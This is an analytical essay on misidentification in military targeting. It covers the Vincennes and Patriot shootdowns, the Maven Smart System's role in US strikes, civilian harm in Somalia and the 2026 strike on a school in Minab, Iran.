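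Crowe probably underrates the altitude report, because most of the other evidence barely separated an F-14 from an airliner. Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and Airbuses usually climbed at 350 to 370, so the recorded speed of about 380 had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The aircraft's failure to answer warnings was also weak evidence. An attacker might ignore them, but an airline pilot busy with take-off might not be listening to the distress frequency, and the warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft being addressed. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

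The crew's experience may also have given them a misleading base rate. In the month before, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so a crew that went by past challenges would almost always have expected a military aircraft. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July. Neither the record of challenges nor the count of commercial flights gives the right base rate for a low aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas.

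### Patriot's false missiles

Patriot's software classifies each track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers IFF. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see the result as an icon. A missile icon alone does not show how narrowly the track met the criteria.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq on the night of 22 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the jet began its descent, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad, to cover those in use worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The jet did not answer the IFF challenge, most likely because its transponder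 had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also blamed the software's criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of the aircraft's route. The British account is more convincing because, although a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, the lack of a signal alone could not have caused a jet to be mistaken for a missile.

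On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, and a command centre classified its track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The agreement between the batteries made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

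*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. The Army neither fully corrected this in the software nor taught operators about it. The television reporter Robert Riggs, who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, recalls in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that some supposed ballistic missiles on its screens did not exist and others were US aircraft.

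Crews still relied heavily on the classification. Hawley quotes an official inquiry that described a culture of "trusting the system without question", which he attributes partly to Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Training consisted largely of routine drills. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do.

Kahn and colleagues (2024) argue that the Army and Navy encouraged opposite errors. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could fail. In some of the Patriot incidents, a person still had to confirm the engagement and did so based on a wrong classification. The contrast is plausible, but a comparison of three shootdowns in different wars is too limited to isolate the effect of policy from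 other differences. The Navy's scepticism also had limits. A 1991 training manual quoted in the study warns that IFF may malfunction, but still tells crews to assume that an aircraft is hostile if time is short and the correct reply does not come.

The software also had very few real missiles to detect during the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the whole war, and two of them (18%) were mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The error rate looks much lower when measured against all coalition flights, at roughly one mistaken shootdown for every 20,000.

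### Would more time or more data have helped?

Rogers had told his commander that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about 12 miles away, which gave him a little over a minute more. During that minute the information reaching him got worse, because people began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The adviser could have read the altitude in front of him in a few seconds, so a longer wait would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the altitude.

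The ship already had the aircraft's altitude, so more altitude data would not have helped, but the crew lacked current information about civilian flights. They had a timetable, but Flight 655 was late, and Fogarty found that US ships had too few suitable radios to talk to air traffic controllers while also monitoring the distress frequency. If a controller had confirmed that an airliner with that Mode III code had just left Bandar Abbas, the case that the aircraft was an F-14 would have been much weaker.

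The Ministry of Defence says that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, even without anyone questioning the first result. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for them, and waiting would have been dangerous if they had been right.

Better communications would probably have saved the Tornado too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to radio their headquarters through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that, with a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet without working IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, but the codes would have made no difference if the jet's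 whole transponder had lost power.

The Defense Science Board found that such isolation was a wider problem. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked the links to share and compare tracks reliably. The main encrypted IFF mode also performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

In the F/A-18 case, shared data made things worse. The first battery was in contact with the command centre, and each new report seemed to confirm the last. The published findings do not explain why both batteries misread the jet, but both used the same type of radar and software, so a flight path that misled one could easily mislead the other. If that happened, the second report should have been given a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it added almost no evidence. A track from a radar aircraft that had followed the jet since take-off would have been far stronger evidence than a report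 from a third Patriot battery. The published findings do not show whether waiting longer would have helped.

Faulty IFF remained a problem two decades later. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF was not working properly and that the crew on duty did not know. A missing reply was therefore almost no evidence that an aircraft was hostile. But the Navy found that people on board ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain.

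### What carries over to planned strikes

Rogers's time limit came mostly from the threat he believed he faced. At 380 knots, an aircraft 12 miles away would reach the ship in under two minutes, and it was already close enough to fire some of Iran's missiles. He could not wait for certainty without putting his crew at risk. Crowe said at a news conference that Rogers never got clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). By that reasoning, an unidentified aircraft is presumed hostile until something shows otherwise.

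It does not apply to a planned strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow. The attacker usually sets the pace of such a strike, because commanders decide how many targets they want each day and how many people review them. The four reviewers in the first section had less time for each candidate because more candidates arrived, not because any target had become more urgent. Unlike an air-defence crew, which cannot slow down an incoming missile, a headquarters in that position can add reviewers or approve fewer targets.

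Some targets fall in between. A strike on a launcher that is about to fire at a city has a real deadline, because people could die if it comes too late. A strike on a commander who is about to drive away also has a deadline, but missing it may only mean that the attacker has to find him again. Staff who mark both targets "time-sensitive" hide that difference from whoever approves the strike.

Even when the threat limits the time to decide, planners can make a rushed decision less likely. The British inquiry found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. Narrower criteria for identifying missiles might have kept the Patriot system from displaying the aircraft as one. Before a planned strike, planners can similarly test the software on the civilian vehicles and buildings in the area and tell reviewers which ones it tends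 to mistake for targets.

The lesson about displays applies most directly to targeting buildings. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested adding whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The equivalent for a building might be to show the date of the latest image and any sign that its use has changed next to the target's name, instead of in a file the reviewer has to open. The two F/A-18 cases suggest also showing which sensor each report came from and whether that sensor was working.

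## The Maven Smart System in the US military

US headquarters now use the Maven Smart System (MSS) to prepare strikes. It shows sensor data, stored records, candidate targets and available weapons on one map, and a user can process a target from detection to strike without leaving the program. Officials have given several figures for how much faster this makes targeting, but rarely with any measure of how often the software or its users are wrong.

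### From drone video to targeting software

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project until late 2021. Much of what outsiders know about those years comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that the Pentagon classifies the project's budget and that for years reporters have been unable to use freedom-of-information requests.

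The first algorithms went to a base in Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less trouble. The software processed each frame of video separately, so if it recognised a vehicle in one frame and missed it in the next, the marker on the screen flickered. It also marked everything it recognised, whether or not the analysts were interested, and they soon stopped using it.

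The project then sent someone who knew their work to sit with them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on his shoulder. Opinions began to change during a live raid, when an algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom none of the human observers had seen. Manson says the software was still "extremely shonky for years after that".

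Google supplied some of the early algorithms but chose not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the interface that became MSS. From 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, developed it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers and programmers worked in 90-day cycles, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets (Probasco, *Building the Tech Coalition*, 2024).

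After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find possible targets and pass their locations to the Ukrainians. The corps called the targets "points of interest" to avoid suggesting that the United States was taking part in the war. Kraus reports that it sent 70 of these on some days and 267 on the busiest.

MSS has since spread to every US combatant command. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a permanent budgeted programme, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

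### How a detection becomes a strike option

The process starts with data feeds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. It cites industry contacts who say the number has since grown significantly. The sources MSS can combine include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, many in incompatible formats. Before MSS, analysts sometimes had to gather printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor estimates that they spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it.

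To show all this on one map, software has to translate it into a common data model. A vehicle on video and a burst of radio traffic arrive as different kinds of file, but each can become an object with a type, position, time and source. Programs can then sort, search and associate these objects. The translation can also hide differences in quality, because two symbols may look equally precise even if one position is accurate to ten metres and the other to several kilometres.

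Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each object they recognise as a potential target. A person is then supposed to check the label, and MSS makes this quick. CSIS infers that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but having a checking step doesn't show how carefully people check. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Approving that quickly would be reasonable for tanks in an open field, where a glance is enough, but worrying for vans in a town.

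When the user selects a target, MSS finds the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. In the version Probasco studied, a request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, the user can watch the results in the same program. Because the ranking is based on the assumption that the target is the right one, a clear first choice of weapon does not increase the match probability.

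People still make the final decision, but they do less of the work before it. In 2023 and 2024 Manson studied a decision cycle in which people had been involved at six points. With MSS, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and a person was becoming a supervisor at one. Palantir says its software can automate more of the process if a military wants it to. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier approved and forwarded target information from a phone or tablet. In another example from Palantir, the software sent a target directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. The pilot would be a poor last check on the target's identity unless the message included the evidence.

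The newest part of MSS uses language models through a Palantir product called AIP. An analyst can ask questions in ordinary English, upload documents and get suggestions for what to do next. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time. This puts another step between the reviewer and the evidence. A reviewer can immediately check a yellow box against the image it appears on, but a sentence such as "vehicle activity at the site has increased since Tuesday" might depend on hundreds of boxes, and nobody could tell from the sentence how many were mistakes.

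These tools first ran on Anthropic's Claude model. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with a designation that bars its suppliers from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. CSIS found it unclear which model would replace Claude. Whoever makes the replacement will have to test the summaries again, since a different model may leave out different information.

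### What a user can open behind a detection

When the software finds something in imagery, the user can view the image or video itself and switch to other sensors' data on the same place. This is much better access than in Christo's case, which offered only the score. Manson has also heard the argument that MSS could make the military more accountable, because every piece of data is tagged and investigators could trace it afterwards. That would help most with finding out what went wrong.

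Probasco explains that MSS can also restrict data and change the display according to a user's role and security clearance, which lets allies share the system. Two people discussing the same candidate target may therefore see different evidence. For example, an analyst might have seen the original intercept, while the officer who approves the strike has only a line of text about it.

The descriptions by CSIS and Probasco don't establish whether a yellow box comes with a score, or whether anyone has calibrated that score against outcomes. They also don't establish whether the user sees the date of the stored record next to the target, or whether a language model's answer links to each source it used. Probasco deliberately left out operational details because the military was still using the system. Secrecy about particular sensors is easy to justify, but there is less reason to conceal whether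 a screen shows the age of a record.

Manson thinks outsiders cannot judge whether staff vet targets properly without also knowing how long each decision takes and how many sources staff use to corroborate each target.

### What the speed figures measure

MSS may well greatly reduce the staff needed for targeting, but the best-known comparison, which implies a hundredfold reduction, probably exaggerates the effect. In that comparison, about 20 people matched a targeting cell that more than 2,000 supported in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two numbers may not count the same kinds of work. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, but according to Probasco, at least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, helped to build MSS, and company engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. The 2003 staff were also fighting a war, while the 18th Airborne Corps achieved its result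 in exercises.

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and the system passed the target to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. That "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. Brigadier General John Cogbill said that by 2024 it took less than one, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The time was saved in transferring a target between two units, not in reviewing the evidence.

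In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's imagery analysis, said that one targeting cell in a recent exercise had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports the speech, in which he did not name the cell. His figure covers much more of the process, including decision time, but it doesn't show whether the review itself got shorter.

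In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from MSS. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. Central Command has confirmed that it used AI tools, and Manson's reporting identified MSS as one of them, but she points out that AI may not be the reason for the total. The number of strikes on the first day of a war also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets staff have prepared in advance. An air base adds one to the total whether staff studied it for months and approved it the week before or looked at it for one minute that morning.

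A count of targets struck includes any mistakes. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab on that first day.

Manson has also published estimates that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). "Process" could mean anything from drawing a box to completing a file for a commander. If it meant that a person made a decision on each target, one reviewer working around the clock would have about 17 seconds per target. Manson warns that the pace is eroding people's ability to cross-check.

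### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hope that MSS will let a unit make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. Both Probasco and Whitworth say these decisions include choosing and dismissing targets, so the goal is not 1,000 strikes. One person making all 1,000 decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing them equally would each have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else during the hour.

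Dividing the work differently could change the time per candidate considerably. If two people had to check every candidate independently, each check could take only 36 seconds. If only four of the 20 were qualified to decide, they would have about 14 seconds per candidate. If a single commander had to look at all 1,000, the time would again be 3.6 seconds each, however many assistants prepared the files.

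But 72 seconds is an average, and a sensible cell would spend more time on some candidates than on others. Suppose that 900 of the candidates are obvious false alarms that take ten seconds each to dismiss. That uses 9,000 of the 72,000 seconds available and leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100, which is enough to open a recent image and compare it with the stored record. If half the candidates need a proper look, each of those gets only a little over two minutes. The goal could be compatible with careful review if most decisions are easy and reviewers can tell which ones are not. The second condition is harder to meet, because a civilian building with an out-of-date record may look like an easy case.

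On its busiest day, the 18th Airborne Corps sent 267 points of interest to Ukraine, or about 11 an hour. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is about 90 times that rate, although it includes dismissals and the Ukrainian figure does not. At the Army's rate, even 99% accuracy would mean ten wrong decisions an hour.

### Accuracy

Exercises like Scarlet Dragon are a good opportunity to measure accuracy and speed together, because the organisers know where every practice target is. They can count how many targets the cell found, how many it missed and how many of its candidates were not targets, and they can time each decision. A second cell could attempt the same task without the software for comparison.

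Probasco reports that the project hired a company, MORSE, to evaluate the software continuously. Soldiers noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with the developers to improve it. In other cases they switched algorithms off because accuracy had fallen. These are encouraging signs that the users, unlike the Patriot crews, did not simply trust the system. But General Michael Kurilla, who championed MSS, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, and officials have focused on efficiency since. Neither Whitworth's "hours to minutes" in Breaking Defense nor Cogbill's 743 minutes in Army Times comes with an error rate.

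The published accuracy figures mostly describe Maven's first models, and they appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson also puts the accuracy of the first models below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

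The software had to work in unfamiliar landscapes, which may explain some of the difference. But "accuracy" can also mean two different things. If footage contains 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them, along with 100 rocks, sheds and shadows, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its 180 detections are wrong. A developer could correctly quote the first figure and an analyst the second. The analyst's figure is closer to the match probability that a reviewer needs.

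These numbers are too old to apply to the software of 2026, which has had eight more years of training data and uses better models. The drop in new terrain is still relevant, because a military can't collect footage of every place in every season before it fights there. The laboratory tests of lighting in the command-vehicle example showed the same weakness.

More recent official statements tend to concern volume. Whitworth said that computer vision had helped analysts sort 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, the Army's V Corps describes a much shorter decision cycle as the most significant benefit of its AI tools. Sorting more images should turn up more true targets, but unless the error rate has fallen, it will also turn up more false ones that somebody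 has to reject.

### The vehicle at Barisha

One of the few strikes that researchers have publicly connected to a Maven detection took place in 2019 near the Syrian village of Barisha, during a US special forces raid on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, recounts the strike and relies on Manson's book for Maven's role.

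A man named Barakat was in a vehicle about 300 metres from the raid. He later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

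If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a detection test. The error was in deciding that the people inside were a threat, which a box around a vehicle can't establish. On the British scale, the software had recognized the object as a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it and why it was there. With troops nearby, the commander may have had little time to find out. Shabibi's account does not include what else the commander saw or how long the decision took, so it is not enough to judge whether the commander relied too heavily on the software.

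The detection does seem to have been a necessary step, since the observers had missed the vehicle and might have gone on missing it without Maven. This complicates a common argument that better detection saves civilians. After a US drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Software could save people by spotting a child whom a drone crew had overlooked, but at Barisha it apparently brought civilians to the attention of a commander who then mistook them for enemies. Which effect is more common depends on how staff identify objects after detecting them.

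### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also examined civilian harm in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars records local reports of strikes and casualties there, and the investigation compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike and the changes between the two periods are calculated from them.

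| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

The Intercept published the investigation as Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The headline is accurate about the order of events, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise in deaths. The article acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is almost impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved it.

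Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The increase in risk per strike is uncertain. If civilians were harmed in 9 of the first 64 strikes and 31 of the later 153, which roughly fits the published proportions, a difference that large would occur more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

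Maven could still have caused the extra strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but US policy also changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

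Later strike counts support the policy explanation. Common Dreams cites 48 US airstrikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the military had announced 91 strikes that year by early November 2026, with Trump back in office. Maven improved and spread widely during Biden's term, yet annual strikes fell well below the 2019 level. These are different counts from Airwars's, but they suggest that the number of strikes depends much more on who is president than on the software.

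Maven's arrival date is also a poor guide to when it could have had an effect. Analysts in Somalia disconnected the first version because they found it useless, so it can't have caused any rise in civilian deaths in those early months, when nobody was using it. After the analysts started using it again, it might have contributed to some strikes and prevented others.

Changes in reporting could also distort the comparison. If journalists and monitoring groups paid more attention to Somalia as the bombing increased, they would have recorded a larger share of the deaths. Strikes from 2016 may have left fewer traces for researchers to find. On the other hand, 25 and 79 are minimum figures, and news of deaths in areas controlled by the militant group al-Shabaab may never have reached anyone who could record them.

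The military's count is far lower. US Africa Command once said that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, according to Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. Both died in an April 2018 strike, and the command admitted the deaths only after a year of denials, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. It has since confirmed five civilian deaths in total, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167. Five deaths are too few to show a trend. In 2025, the command stopped sharing casualty estimates for new strikes.

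Bot Mutiny notes that the Intercept's article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson did reply, calling Maven's technology critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. The Somali figures don't support the claim about protecting civilians, since they show no fall in civilian harm per strike after Maven arrived. But so much else changed that the figures can't rule out a benefit.

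A better comparison would use only the nine months between March and December 2017 as the "before" period, when the looser rules were reportedly in force but Maven had not yet arrived. The investigation combined those months with 15 under the stricter rules. If strikes in the nine months harmed civilians as often as later strikes did, the looser rules would be the more likely cause. If harm rose only after analysts began to rely on Maven, the case against the software would be much stronger, especially if the military disclosed which strikes had started with a Maven detection.

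## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Nearly all the evidence indicates that the missile was American and hit the building US planners had chosen. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, and a US target record still listed it as military about ten years after a fence was built between it and the base. Accounts differ on why nobody corrected the record and on whether the Maven Smart System contributed to the mistake.

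The Pentagon has not accepted responsibility or published its investigation. The satellite images and videos are public, but almost everything known about what went wrong inside the US military comes from anonymous officials.

### The morning of the strike

AP (2026) reconstructed the morning's events from videos, satellite images and interviews. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably in the building when staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40. They phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

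The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. A father told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*) that he reached the school at 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first explosion came. A satellite image from about 10:30 shows no damage, so the missile seems to have hit after the announcement, while parents were still on their way.

The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Defense One (2026) reports that the newspaper also found precise hits on the school and at least six Guards buildings. On 4 March the US military showed journalists a map of its strikes, and one of the markers was where Minab is, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

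President Trump at first blamed Iran and later said people might never know what had happened. But Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting.

### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 108 to 182, partly because news outlets report Iranian state media's figure of 168 differently. AP gives it as the total, while a CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults.

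| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital on the first day, through a resident who spoke to AP | At least 108 | A count of bodies, which the doctors thought was too low |
| Iranian state media, in AP's version | 168 | Everyone killed |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen's version | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | At least 175 | Mostly children |
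| Airwars, in AP's account | 157 to 168 | Names for 123 children and 34 adults |

Airwars' count is probably the most reliable because its researchers spent months matching deaths to names. If 168 children had died, the researchers would have missed 45 of them, so 168 was more likely the total death toll, including adults. Their list may still be incomplete because the explosion left many bodies unrecognisable and families feared punishment for talking to outsiders.

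### A naval base that became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building as part of the Guards' compound. The Washington Post dates the wall around it to 2015 and its separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times found that the nearby watchtowers had been removed, that the school had three public entrances, that a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and that the walls had been painted blue and pink. The play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), the Turkish outlet Harici's summary of a CNN investigation.

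The school had ties to the Guards. It was one of more than 30 schools with the same name that served families close to the Guards or other state institutions, and AP reports that some pupils were children of officers at the base. An analyst could therefore have correctly recorded these ties, but neither they nor a location next to a base makes a working primary school a lawful target.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement, MARS, is years late.

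The record that reached Central Command labelled the school building as a military target, and officers there used it to work out the coordinates. Sources disagree about the type of target. One told The Washington Post that the building had been listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. NBC's military sources, quoted by SOFX, said the missile "did not go off target".

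In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but did not update the database. AP's source, a US official, said the analyst had identified the building as a school, while other accounts mention only "changes". The difference matters because a note identifying a school should stop a strike, whereas someone would still have to interpret a note about new walls and a painted yard.

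### An investigation without a published report

Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. He submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports.

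Cohen found in July that commanders had never ordered the last of the three usual stages of damage assessment. The first two had established within a week that a US strike hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said skipping it was unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, because the agencies that would do the assessment might have been involved in the mistake. It is reasonable to keep the DIA from judging itself, but that does little to justify withholding the interviews. One source said Central Command let only a handful of officers see them, although they could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

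In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says the report had been nearly finished for months. There was still no sign of a release in early December.

Several news organisations have reported that an outdated record led to the strike. The same anonymous officials may have spoken to more than one of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the site's history and the precision of the hits also fit this explanation, and that evidence is public and does not depend on officials. No such evidence yet supports claims about who ignored a warning or who trusted Maven too much.

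### Old records, hurried commanders and Maven

In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably ordinary human error. Investigators had considered whether AI or other data-processing software was at fault, but the officials said this was unlikely. Albergotti (2026) makes this argument most fully in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The base was a fixed target, which US staff select in advance, probably from a list built up over decades. The military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

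Such an error has happened before without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA, using old maps, mistook the building for the headquarters of an arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had checked the site.

The comparison with Belgrade does not rule out a role for software in 2026, however. Two people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that it had sped up the campaign, and the newspaper reported that during planning Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The newspaper couldn't establish whether the school was among the hundreds of locations that staff added in the last weeks before the war. Even if the record was decades old, Maven may have moved it up the list or made it look more current than it was.

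Defense One (2026) concluded in March that Maven had let targeting move too fast for the people who were supposed to validate each step. The evidence at that point was mostly the pace of the campaign and the fact that a mistake had occurred, but a slower headquarters working from the same record could have made the same mistake.

CNN's July investigation shifted attention to senior commanders. Three sources said the databases automatically warned that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). A senior officer had to approve each target before it entered the strike list, and two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Analysts had too many records to update before the war, so they began with moving targets and threats to US forces. The base at Minab was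 a fixed site, and its record was still more than ten years old.

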